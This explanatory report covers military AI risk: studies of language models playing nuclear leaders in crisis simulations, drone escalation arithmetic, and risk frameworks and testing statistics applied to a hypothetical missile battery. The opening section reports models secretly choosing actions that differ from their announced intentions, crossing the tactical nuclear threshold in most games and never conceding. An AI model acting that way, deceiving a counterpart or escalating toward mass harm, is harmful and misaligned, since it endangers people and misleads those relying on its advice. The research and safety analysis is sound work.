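Some researchers now put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of countries in simulated crises. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more immediate concern is that models will shape the advice those humans receive.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

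At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in all its games with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, however, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other features.

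The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only that model was notified, so the opponent saw the action without any indication that it was unintended. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found models much less inclined to choose nuclear weapons. They gave eight models standalone multiple-choice questions, including 76 escalation scenarios. In these scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, and most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

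Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across the two sides. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. Payne's models also faced an opponent and could win or lose, which probably accounts for much of the rest.

The models' answers are also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same question five times, with the options in a different order, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that, in a game where only the language changed, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

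This sensitivity can be useful. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, told a model to write down private thoughts about de-escalation before it acted. This short instruction cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76. They tested only one small model and did not measure whether its simulated countries achieved their aims. A cautious model may be easy to exploit, as GPT-5.2 was in Payne's open-ended games, where it lost every game to the other models.

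None of these simulations can establish how likely a real crisis is to escalate. The designers choose the scenario and the available actions, and both strongly affect the result. Human players know that nobody will die, which Lin-Greenberg thinks may lead them to take more risks than they would in reality. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and his rates can't be checked against real events because great powers have never fought a nuclear war with each other. Newer models released since these tests may also behave differently.

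Simulations are more useful for comparing groups within the same game. Lin-Greenberg changed only the kind of aircraft, so the difference between his teams is more informative than the fact that three out of three teams proposed strikes. Payne's 95 per cent figure has no human group for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same US–China crisis.

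### Adding the two effects together

Uncrewed systems may therefore cause more incidents while making each one less likely to escalate. Suppose a country's crewed aircraft have 10 incidents a year with a rival, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating, which gives 1.0 expected escalations a year. The country then switches to uncrewed aircraft, which have 30 incidents a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of escalating, or 1.2 expected escalations. The expected number of escalations rises by a fifth even though each incident is less likely to escalate.

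Incidents can rise faster than the number of missions. If a country flies 1,500 uncrewed missions instead of 1,000 crewed ones, and its rival fires at 2 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent because nobody is on board, incidents rise from 10 to 30. An analyst who looked only at the country's own decisions would miss the rival's greater willingness to fire.

| Invented case | Incidents a year | Chance that each escalates | Expected escalations a year |
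|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 10% | 1.0 |
| Uncrewed aircraft replace them | 30 | 4% | 1.2 |
| Uncrewed aircraft fly as well as them | 10 crewed and 30 uncrewed | 10% and 4% | 2.2 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, surveillance only | 30 | 2% | 0.6 |
| Uncrewed aircraft, strikes | 30 | 10% | 3.0 |

Total harm also depends on how severe the escalations are. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that he expects drones to make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. If an escalation over an uncrewed aircraft did less than about five-sixths as much harm as one over a crewed aircraft, the switch in the second row would lower total harm after all.

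The case for drones is stronger in surveillance than in strikes. Lin-Greenberg's teams reacted mildly to the loss of a surveillance drone, and he cites an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that drones can prevent crises by revealing a rival's preparations early. Strikes are different because restraint depends on what the victim has lost. If an uncrewed aircraft kills a rival's soldiers, the rival has as much reason for anger as if a pilot had killed them. The last row of the table therefore uses the same 10 per cent chance as for crewed aircraft.

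When nuclear forces are nearby, the added risk of nuclear war can outweigh every other effect on expected deaths. Kallenborn describes the fear that networks of sensors and uncrewed vehicles could one day find every nuclear submarine, threatening a country's ability to retaliate, although he thinks the reality is likely to be more complex. A country with that fear might mistake a routine survey for preparation for a first strike. If each escalation near nuclear forces carried an additional 1-in-1,000 chance of a nuclear war that killed a million people, it would add 1,000 expected deaths, far more than the number of pilots saved.

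The risk of escalation also depends on whether the other side can tell that a machine acted and whether anyone ordered it to. A rival that believes an attack was a malfunction may accept an apology. But even a truthful explanation has to arrive before the rival responds, and it will come too late if the rival's weapons have already fired back automatically.

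## Using risk frameworks to find where correction is needed

An engineer or an officer can't work out what to change from a general worry that autonomous weapons may kill the wrong people or start a war, and the worry may even lead them to change the wrong thing. Lewis gives the example of Tony Hayward, who promised to make safety his top priority when he became chief executive of BP in 2007. His new rules required staff to put lids on their coffee cups while walking and forbade them to text while driving. Three years later the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, and a US commission blamed management failures that had left people unable to identify the risks they faced.

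A risk framework is a procedure for tracing a worry to a specific fault and finding a specific remedy. Lewis's and Blanchard and colleagues' frameworks come from research on military AI, while MIL-STD-882 and System-Theoretic Process Analysis come from safety engineering. The four frameworks look for faults in different places, which is easiest to see when they are applied to the same case.

### A battery that may fire on a friendly jet

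A hypothetical missile battery guards an airbase. In automatic mode, its software fires at anything fast that is heading for the base, unless the crew stops it. The software treats an object as friendly if it answers an IFF signal or flies inside an agreed corridor for returning aircraft. Three rules affect a jet on its way home:

- The battery may fire at objects up to 60 km away.
- Pilots keep their IFF equipment off over enemy territory and switch it on 40 km from the base.
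- Air headquarters can move the corridor at any time and tells pilots by radio, but the battery loads the new corridor only once every six hours.

A jet at 900 km/h takes 80 seconds to fly from 60 km to 40 km. In that time, the software can recognise it as friendly only by the corridor it is flying in. If headquarters has just moved the corridor, the battery still has the old one and may fire at a pilot who has followed every instruction. This can happen with all the equipment working, unlike in 2003, when Patriot shot down a Tornado whose IFF was probably broken.

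### Lewis's framework

Lewis divides the ways armed forces control the use of force into three parts. *Operations* include the rules of engagement, the commander's intent, planning and the final decision to fire. *Institutional development* covers the design and testing of equipment, the concepts for using it, and training. *Law and policy* shape both. He puts assessment, the systematic study of what went wrong and why, at the centre because it shows which part needs correcting.

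His main example is Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, thought that civilian casualties were undermining the whole mission. Analysts went through several hundred incidents and identified the main causes separately for air strikes, checkpoints, artillery fire and vehicle movements. The force then made changes that took effect well before a soldier had to decide whether to fire:

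- **Guidance.** McChrystal told his forces to give priority to protecting civilians, and limited certain kinds of military action. The force also corrected a shortcoming in its Tactical Directive that had survived four earlier versions.
- **Planning.** Units placed their troops differently and put snipers in key positions beforehand, so they had less need of artillery and bombs.
- **Intelligence.** Surveillance teams spent more time learning what normal life in an area looked like, which made soldiers less likely to mistake it for enemy activity.
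- **Training.** Centres in the United States taught the lessons to troops before they deployed, and soldiers received a handbook based on real incidents.

Civilian casualties caused by the force fell over time. Lewis thinks a key reason was that soldiers had fewer decisions to make under pressure. The force made many changes at once while the enemy was changing its tactics, so we can't tell how much each change helped. For this reason, the analysts repeated their studies to look for measures that no longer worked and for new causes of harm.

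Lewis proposes treating autonomous systems in the same way. If a machine has a known weakness, the force can change the planning and guidance around it without waiting for a new machine. Lewis cites an average of 91 months for a US acquisition programme to go from the first analysis of requirements to the first available system, while a commander can issue new guidance in a day.

For the battery, analysts might begin with the logs of past exercises. Suppose the software wrongly labelled friendly jets as hostile on 14 of 400 return flights, and 12 of those errors came within six hours of a change to the corridor. The corridor update, rather than the radar, is the likely cause. Planners could route returning jets outside the battery's range, instructors could teach crews to expect false alarms after a change, and policy could reserve automatic mode for times when headquarters expects a missile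 attack.

Lewis also explains why such a fault might go unnoticed until the battery was autonomous. Communication breakdowns are common in military operations, but they often do no harm because people keep talking and sort out the confusion. An autonomous system may have few chances to communicate before it acts. A crew that approved each shot might have phoned headquarters about a strange track, but the software would have fired without that check.

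This approach is limited because it depends on a record of incidents and exercises. A new battery has no past incidents, and a rare fault may not appear in exercises. The framework also has no rule for choosing between a new flight route, better training and a stricter policy.

*AI Safety* (Lewis 2019), a plan for the US Navy, uses the cause of a risk to help determine who should work on it. The Navy would need help from companies and universities to address general weaknesses of AI, such as unpredictability and openness to tampering, but it could study risks tied to a particular mission through its own experiments. The battery's problem is tied to a particular mission, since it comes from how one base manages its airspace.

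Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, offer a way to search for faults before an accident happens. They collected 565 questions about risk from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. The questions fall under 13 headings, including command and control, the adequacy of testing, and the length and area of a mission. An engineer can rewrite a question as a contract requirement, and a commander can use it as a check before an operation. For the battery, "Can the crew see how old the corridor data is?" would become "The system shall display the age of its corridor data", which an inspector can test. No commander could work through all 565 questions before every mission, so somebody has to pick the ones that matter for each system.

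### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

Blanchard and colleagues adapt a framework that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for climate risks. It divides a risk into four parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the battery example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | a possible source of harm | software that fires automatically, out to 60 km, with an old corridor |
| Exposure | the people and things within reach | friendly aircrew, airliners, villagers under falling wreckage |
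| Vulnerability | what makes them easy to harm | pilots have their IFF off and don't know that the battery has the old corridor |
| Response | measures that limit the harm | the crew can stop a shot or destroy the missile in flight |

These parts can make one another worse. An old corridor or a silent IFF does no harm alone, but together they can kill the pilot. Blanchard and colleagues call this compounding. In a cascade, one problem sets off the next. For example, a neighbouring battery might mistake the first battery's missile for an enemy one.

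They also include pressures from outside the system. Governments may rush a weapon into service without full testing, or countries on a joint mission may follow different rules. If an ally's pilots switch on their IFF at 30 km instead of 40, they spend 120 seconds in danger instead of 80. Regulation also creates risks, since a ban on automatic mode could leave the base open to missiles that a crew would be too slow to stop.

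The exposure row is probably the most useful addition to Lewis's approach. An analyst who studies only past mistakes may never think about airliners or villagers if the battery has not yet harmed any. The table helps less in finding the exact sequence of events leading to the shot. An analyst could fill in all four rows without noticing that the battery loads its corridor only every six hours.

### Their matrix, and what it hides

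Once they have described a risk, Blanchard and colleagues rate it by severity and likelihood. They offer this matrix as an illustration:

| Severity | Likelihood 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
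| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

Likelihood runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), and the first column covers chances up to 20 per cent. Major harm in that column rates "low" whether its chance is 1 per cent or 19 per cent. If the harm is a hundred deaths, the expected number of deaths is 1 in the first case and 19 in the second.

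Blanchard and colleagues adjust the rating for the strength of the knowledge behind it. Assessors classify that knowledge as strong, medium or weak by asking whether they have relevant data and sound assumptions, whether they understand the system, whether experts agree, and whether anyone has looked for surprises. In the paper's example, mistaken targeting has a likelihood of 0–0.20 but the knowledge is weak, so its risk could equal that of an adversarial attack on the weapon with a likelihood of 0.20–0.40 and strong knowledge. Weak knowledge in effect moves mistaken targeting one column to the right, which raises the rating for major harm from "low" to "high".

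Suppose analysts put the chance that the battery shoots down a friendly two-seat jet during a two-month deployment at 5 per cent. The matrix doesn't define its severity levels, so two deaths might count as "major", which rates "low", or as "serious", which rates "negligible". But the estimate comes from exercises without a real enemy, so the analysts would judge the knowledge behind it to be weak, and that judgement raises the rating to "high" either way.

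This caution makes sense for a new weapon, but it lets an official who wants a particular answer easily get it by arguing that the knowledge is strong. It also doesn't solve the problem of the wide first column, because a 1 per cent chance and a 19 per cent chance both move to "high".

### Criticisms of risk matrices, and replies

Louis Anthony Cox made the best-known criticism in a 2008 article that Blanchard and colleagues cite. He showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. The matrix above can do this if, for example, "major" means a hundred deaths and "light" means one.

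- A 19 per cent chance of a hundred deaths is 19 expected deaths, and the matrix rates it "low".
- A 61 per cent chance of one death is 0.61 expected deaths, and the matrix rates it "high".

An army that spent its safety budget on the highest ratings first would start with the risk that is about thirty times smaller.

Another criticism is that the ratings depend on who makes them. Two regulators may rate the same weapon differently, and one regulator may change its rating from year to year. Blanchard and colleagues worry that developers would then not know what the rules required and might stop taking them seriously.

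Researchers have suggested several fixes, including letting categories overlap, so that a 19 per cent chance belongs partly to the first column and partly to the second. This removes the sudden jump at 20 per cent. Nijs Jan Duijm proposed replacing the boxes with continuous scales and drawing uncertainty as a band. The battery's 5 per cent might then appear as a bar from 0.5 to 20 per cent, showing readers how uncertain the estimate is. Neither of these fixes defines "major" harm.

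Blanchard and colleagues call their matrix an initial framework, not a conclusive method. They also think that stating how strong the knowledge behind a rating is makes the subjective part of the rating visible. That seems right, since "low, weak knowledge" is easier to challenge than a plain "low". The matrix is a reasonable way to start a debate about the battery, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two batteries that fall in the same box.

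### Risk appetite

A rating doesn't determine whether anyone should accept the risk. That depends on risk appetite, which Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to decide. They suggest a formula by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy for comparing a principle that the weapon threatens with the interest it serves:

**Priority of the principle = (damage to the principle × its general weight) ÷ (importance of the interest in this situation × its general weight)**

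A higher result favours protecting the principle and restricting the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues don't assign numbers, because any numbers would look arbitrary while states disagree so much. In an invented example, both general weights are 1 and automatic mode's danger to airliners counts as 4. If the base is under heavy missile attack and defending it counts as 16, the result is 0.25. On a quiet day, when defending it counts as 2, the result is 2. The same software could therefore be acceptable during the attack but not on the quiet day.

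The formula is mostly a way to organise a disagreement. Someone who thinks no interest can outweigh the killing of airline passengers will not accept a general weight of 1. The result also depends on the choice of principles. Blanchard and colleagues illustrate the method with the laws of war and just war theory, which focus far more on enemy civilians than on an army's own pilots. The friendly crew in the example might therefore count for little unless someone added a principle to cover them, which the method allows.

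### MIL-STD-882 and its order of preference

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the US military's standard for finding hazards in its equipment and reducing them, from design to disposal. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the 2012 text with one set of changes. According to NDIA, a US defence industry association, the update was meant to bring civilian harm into the safety reviews of future weapons. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that a Pentagon working group found 62 gaps in the standard. The group could recommend a new edition or a switch to a non-government standard. AEDC, an Air Force test organisation, still used the 2023 version in its safety rules in May 2026.

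*MIL-STD-882E* (Gill, 2012) lists the eight steps of the process. The people running a programme write down their approach, identify hazards, assess the risk, choose measures, apply them, check that they work, formally accept the remaining risk, and keep managing it for as long as the equipment exists.

The standard also uses a matrix, but its example probability bands suit rare disasters better. The top band starts at 1 in 10, the next covers 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the lowest is below 1 in a million. Any accident that could kill someone counts as "catastrophic". A 5 per cent chance of shooting down a friendly jet therefore rates "high", the top level, before anyone considers how good the evidence is. The two matrices rate the same event differently because their categories have different boundaries, so a rating means little without the matrix it came from.

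The standard's most useful feature for the battery is its order of preference among remedies:

1. **Eliminate the hazard.** Stop the battery from firing automatically at anything more than 40 km away. Every friendly jet within range should then have its IFF on.
2. **Change the design to reduce the risk.** Send each new corridor to the battery over a data link within seconds.
3. **Add a safety device.** Block automatic fire whenever headquarters has moved the corridor and the battery has not yet loaded the change.
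4. **Add a warning.** Sound an alarm in the same situation, and leave the decision to the crew.
5. **Rely on procedures and training.** Teach the crew to phone headquarters before each shift and ask about the corridor.

NDIA (2023) lists ten features that any replacement for the standard must have, one of which is an order of preference for measures that reduce risk. The measures near the bottom of the order depend on people doing the right thing every time, even when they are tired or under attack. Commanders often choose these measures first because they are cheap and quick.

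The standard's foreword says the Pentagon wants to deal with hazards through engineering "rather than addressing hazards as operational considerations". In Lewis's Afghan example, however, most of the remedies were operational. The approaches differ largely because of timing. An engineer who is still designing the battery should remove the fault, because crews may use the battery for decades, but a commander who already has it and expects an attack tonight has to make do with a new route or a phone call.

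*Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that MIL-STD-882E offers little guidance on specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars.

### How the standard treats software

Engineers can estimate a worn pump's failure rate from other pumps, but software doesn't wear out, and they can learn little about one program from the record of another. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) therefore rates software by how severe the harm could be and how much control the software has, rather than by probability. The rating determines how thoroughly engineers must check the software, and the standard describes this as part of the mandatory process.

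The standard has five categories of software control. The first, autonomous software, can cause harm before anyone or anything is able to intervene. The second, semi-autonomous software, leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. In the third, a person or another system has to complete the command, and there are also independent safeguards. Software in the fourth category only informs decisions, and software in the fifth has no effect on safety.

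The battery's automatic mode belongs in one of the top two categories, depending on whether the crew really has time to stop a shot. Since the harm could be fatal, both require the most thorough checks, including a code review. If a person had to approve each shot, the software might move down to the middle category, which doesn't require a code review. A manufacturer could then skip that review by adding an approval button. The button might not make up for the lost review, because the old corridor would mislead the crew just as it misled the software.

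Local rules can be stricter than the standard. AEDC uses the same method but accepts less risk, so it treats software risks that the standard calls "serious" as "high".

Machine learning is harder to fit into the standard. A speaker at an NDIA conference in October 2023 pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on it. An engineer who reviewed the code thoroughly would still learn almost nothing about which aircraft a trained image-recognition model will misidentify.

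A contract can also require the standard without requiring an analysis of how several systems work together. If the contract names no specific task, only the definitions and general requirements are mandatory, and that analysis is one of the optional tasks. Without it, a manufacturer could examine every circuit in the battery and not learn that pilots switch on their IFF at 40 km.

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate official is willing to accept without further measures. This definition usefully makes someone answerable for the decision, but it sets no limit on the harm and gives no say to the people who may be harmed, such as allied pilots and airline passengers.

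### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts using older methods mostly look for parts that might fail and work out what would follow. With STPA, they identify which commands would be dangerous, and in what circumstances, even if every part works as its designers intended.

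The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999 is a standard example. Investigators thought that the jolt of the unfolding legs had probably triggered the touchdown sensors, causing the software to shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors were sensitive enough to detect a landing, and the software stopped the engines on their signal, as intended, but the designers had not made sure that it would ignore a signal sent before the lander reached the surface.

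An analyst would apply STPA to the battery in four steps:

1. **Name the losses to prevent.** Friendly or civilian people die in an aircraft, or an enemy missile hits the base.
2. **Draw who controls what.** Headquarters directs the pilots and the battery, the crew chooses the mode, and the software commands the launcher. The drawing also shows what information each of them gets back.
3. **Look for unsafe commands.** A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it when it is needed, because somebody gives it when it is dangerous, because it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long.
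4. **Ask what could lead to each unsafe command.** The cause may be a broken part, but it may also be old information or two rules that don't fit together.

The third step would produce a list like this one:

| Command | How it could be unsafe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software: fire | doesn't happen when needed | a missile reaches the base |
| Software: fire | happens when it shouldn't | the battery shoots at a jet in the new corridor |
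| Software: fire | happens too early | the battery shoots before the pilot is due to switch on the IFF |
| Crew: use automatic mode | lasts too long | the mode is still on after the attack, when friendly jets return |
| Headquarters: use the new corridor | reaches people in the wrong order | pilots follow the new corridor while the battery has the old one |

The fault in the last row is outside the battery. The remedy is a rule that headquarters must not send pilots a new corridor until the battery confirms that it has loaded the change. The battery would have to accept updates at any time instead of every six hours, but it would not need a new radar, missile or recognition program. No part is broken, so a search for broken parts would probably have missed the fault.

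The method also examines the crew in the same way as the software. In the fourth step, an analyst would ask what the crew sees in the seconds before a wrong shot. The crew sees a fast object outside the corridor with no IFF reply. The screen doesn't show that the corridor is out of date, so more training in watching it would do little good.

STPA gives no probabilities, so the analyst ends up with a long list and no way of telling which item deserves the money. Omitting probabilities makes sense for software, where they are mostly guesses and MIL-STD-882 doesn't use them either. But they would help with some other items on the list. Headquarters, for example, knows how often it moves the corridor, and the difference between once a day and once a year matters a lot.

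The result also depends on what the analyst includes in the drawing. An analyst who leaves out headquarters will not find the fault in the last row. And with a learned recognition model, an analyst can use STPA to establish that firing at an airliner is unsafe, but not to predict which airliner the model will misclassify as a missile, or in what light or from what angle.

### What each method contributes

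| Method | What it finds in the battery | What it may miss | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | false alarms cluster after corridor changes | faults with no incidents yet | new routes, training and limits on automatic mode |
| Blanchard and colleagues | airliners and villagers are also in danger, and the evidence is weak | the sequence of events behind the shot | better evidence, and conditions that depend on the situation |
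| MIL-STD-882 | a potentially fatal hazard under software control | mismatched rules, if nobody orders the optional analysis | remove the hazard first and rely on training last |
| STPA | headquarters tells the pilots before the battery | how likely each problem is | confirm the new corridor with the battery first |

Using several methods makes sense because their gaps are mostly different. MIL-STD-882 requires engineers to identify hazards but lets them choose how, so they can find hazards with STPA and choose remedies using the standard's order of preference. They could use the exposure list from Blanchard and colleagues before drawing the STPA diagram, since it might add airliners to the losses in the first step. Lewis's assessments become more useful once the battery has a service record. They can also uncover a hazard that all the designers overlooked, as they did when his analysts discovered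 how often misidentification was killing civilians in Afghanistan.

The methods can still lead to different recommendations. The 40 km limit ranks first in the order of preference because it eliminates the 80 seconds of danger. But an enemy missile flying at 1 km a second covers the 20 km between the two distances in 20 seconds, so the battery would have 20 fewer seconds to shoot it down. The fault has a 5 per cent chance of killing two aircrew in each deployment, which is 0.1 expected deaths. If each missile that gets through kills ten people, the limit does more harm than good once it lets through more than one extra missile per hundred deployments.

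The confirmation rule costs much less and deals with the most common cause, but it doesn't help a damaged jet that can't stay in the corridor. Blocking automatic fire until the battery has loaded the new corridor would guard against a lost message from headquarters, but it would leave the base less protected until somebody noticed. An enemy who learned about the block could jam the update just before an attack. The engineers would therefore have to analyze each remedy as they did the original battery, starting with the people it might endanger.

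## Testing the corrections and deciding whether to use the system

Suppose the air force in the battery example adopts the confirmation rule, so headquarters sends pilots a new corridor only after the battery has loaded it. In earlier exercises, the software mislabelled friendly jets on 14 of 400 return flights. In the next exercise, it mislabels them on 2 of 400. If the rule made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 200 times, so the rule probably worked. The analysts should still check that headquarters moved the corridor about as often as before, because fewer moves could also have reduced the errors.

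The battery may still not be safe enough. Two errors in 400 flights are compatible with a true error rate as high as 1.6 per cent. At a base with 50 return flights a day, that rate would mean about four mislabelled jets every five days.

### How many trials it takes

If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a test with no failures, testers usually set an upper limit on *p* at the value that would have given that result only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Each failure during the test raises the number of trials they need to support the same claim.

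| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or worse | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 or worse | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 or worse | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

Testers have to set the number of trials in advance. If they keep adding trials until the record looks good, they will sometimes pass a bad system by luck. Short tests are also easy to pass. A weapon that fails on average once in 1,000 uses has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without failing.

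Showing that a correction made a difference can also take many cases. To detect a fall in errors from 2 per cent to 1 per cent with 80 per cent power, testers need about 2,300 cases for each version of the system, old and new. Even then, they would miss a real fall of that size one time in five. With 500 cases for each version, they would detect it about one time in four. Testers needed far fewer cases to show that the confirmation rule made a difference, because it removed most of the errors at once.

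Engineers can save effort by replaying the same recordings through the old and new software. If the new version corrects half of the old errors and makes no new ones, about 800 recordings are enough. A replay tests only recognition, though, since the people and vehicles in a recording can't react to what the machine does.

These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Trials of the hundred identical machines with a shared flaw would not be independent. After a 30-day trial, or 3,000 machine-days, with no wrongful attacks, a tester might claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, although the true rate in that example was 1 in 200. Because all the machines meet the same conditions on the same day, the trial gives only 30 independent results, which can rule out only a flaw that appears on about 10 per cent of days or more.

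Trials can also differ from real use in simple ways, such as the time of day. If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure but only 100 of them take place at night, those 100 show only that its failure rate at night is below about 3 per cent. An army that plans to fight at night has learned much less than the total suggests.

### Simulation, updates and an enemy who adapts

No army can stage 30,000 live missile attacks, so engineers run most trials in simulation. They can run a million simulated flights in a night, but a clean record measures only the failure rate inside the simulator. The F-22's computer crash at the date line would have appeared in a simulator only if somebody had thought to simulate the crossing and had modelled the software's clock correctly. Simulation is most useful for finding faults and for choosing which conditions to test live. If the live results differ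 from the simulator's predictions, testers should trust the simulator less in conditions they haven't tested live.

After a software update, testing only the part that changed may miss new faults. Conn (2025) explains that a weapon's sensors, code, networks and user inputs depend on one another, so an error in one can cause errors in the others. If a full test takes 3,000 live trials and an army can run 100 a day, the test takes a month. An army that updates the software every two weeks will therefore never finish testing the version it uses. It could release important updates less often, or reuse some of the old evidence by showing that the new version behaves identically on a large set of old cases. Neither option is attractive to an army whose enemy changes its jamming every week.

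Networked systems require many more tests. If any of ten sensors can feed any of five analysis programs, which can direct any of eight weapons, there are 400 combinations. Running 3,000 trials of each would take 1.2 million trials. Engineers can reduce that number by assuming that some parts don't affect one another, but they need to test that assumption too.

An average failure rate becomes unreliable when the enemy adapts. If a recognition program errs in 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases but in 5 per cent of cases where a certain pattern is visible, the relevant figure becomes 5 per cent once the enemy starts using the pattern. Testers should therefore report results for the worst conditions they can find as well as the average.

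### Learning from staged use and incident reports

Testing before use can't resolve every uncertainty, so a force can introduce the system in stages and collect evidence at each one. The battery could begin in shadow mode, in which it labels every aircraft but can't fire. At 50 return flights a day, a month in shadow mode would give 1,500 cases at almost no risk, and analysts could check each label against flight records. The air force could then allow automatic fire, at first only in a sector that friendly aircraft don't use and later in the others.

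Each stage needs a stopping rule that the commander sets in advance. One such rule is to halt at the first wrongful attack in the first 500 uses. A weapon that fails once in 100 uses would almost certainly trigger this rule, but one that fails once in 1,000 would pass 61 per cent of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95 per cent of the time. Staged use also exposes real people to a system that is still under test, so the early stages should take place where a failure would do little harm.

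Later stages depend on honest incident reports. A report of three wrongful attacks means little without the number of uses. Reports of near misses are also valuable because near misses are more common than deaths. Under-reporting weakens the statistics. If units report only one wrongful attack in four, 3,000 uses with no reported wrongful attacks show only that the actual rate is below about 1 in 250.

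Such gaps occur in practice. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military admitted to its biggest civilian harm incidents in years but has not accounted for dozens of victims from 2025. An army that can't say how many civilians its existing weapons kill lacks a baseline for judging an autonomous one. Reports from hospitals, journalists and local people can fill some of the gaps, as long as someone outside the unit compares them with the unit's records.

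### Four possible decisions

At some point an official has to decide with incomplete evidence. There are four main options.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use | even a cautious estimate of the risk compares well with the realistic alternative, for each group affected | the residual risk |
| Use within limits | the evidence is good for some conditions but not others | less military value |
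| Delay | a feasible test could change the decision | the harm done by the existing method in the meantime |
| Withdraw | a new failure, an update or an enemy tactic has undermined the evidence | the force needs another way to do the task |

Delaying the use of a system can lead to more deaths than it prevents. In the hypothetical supply example, switching 1,000 trips each month to uncrewed trucks saved 3.5 crew members a month but killed 0.5 more civilians. If those estimates are right, 21 more soldiers and three fewer civilians would die during a six-month wait for better evidence. The wait could still be worthwhile if engineers learned how to protect the civilians or found a rare kind of disaster that the estimates had missed.

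For the battery, limited use of automatic mode looks best. Suppose missile attacks last an hour and two friendly jets return during each one. At the upper estimate of 1.6 per cent, automatic mode would mislabel 0.032 jets per attack. If it shot down every mislabelled jet and killed both people on board, the expected toll would be 0.064 deaths per attack. Assuming each missile kills ten people, automatic mode is worth using during attacks if it stops just one more missile in every 150 or so. On a day without attacks, it would stop no missiles and put 50 returning jets at risk.

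Someone then has to accept the residual risk, which is what remains after the corrective measures. Under MIL-STD-882E, the higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A programme manager can accept medium and low risks, while the service's head of acquisition must accept high ones. A representative of the equipment's future users must also agree to the more serious risks.

A signed approval provides more protection if it covers a specific version of the software, a stated error rate and stated conditions of use. Otherwise people may treat approval of one version over open desert as approval of every later version over a city. Commanders also need the power to withdraw a system without asking the official who approved it, since they will often be the first to see it fail.

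### What limits on use achieve, and what they cost

Limits on where and how a force uses a weapon can lower risk without any change to its software.

| Limit | Risk it mainly lowers | Cost in military use |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as incoming missiles only | attacks on civilians who resemble fighters | the weapon can't attack enemy soldiers on foot |
| Area | attacks on towns, neutral ships or a third state's forces | the enemy can stay just outside the boundary |
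| Duration | attacks after the situation has changed | the weapon can't wait for a hidden target |
| Number of attacks | many wrongful attacks from one shared flaw | the force may not be able to stop a mass attack |

Suppose 20 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the area a weapon is searching, and the software mistakes one in 1,000 for a missile launcher. The expected number of wrongful attacks is 0.05 for a search of two and a half hours and 0.01 for a half-hour search. The shorter limit lowers the risk per weapon by four-fifths, but if the launcher is still hidden, the army may send four more weapons. Together, the five half-hour searches would expose civilians to as much searching as one long flight.

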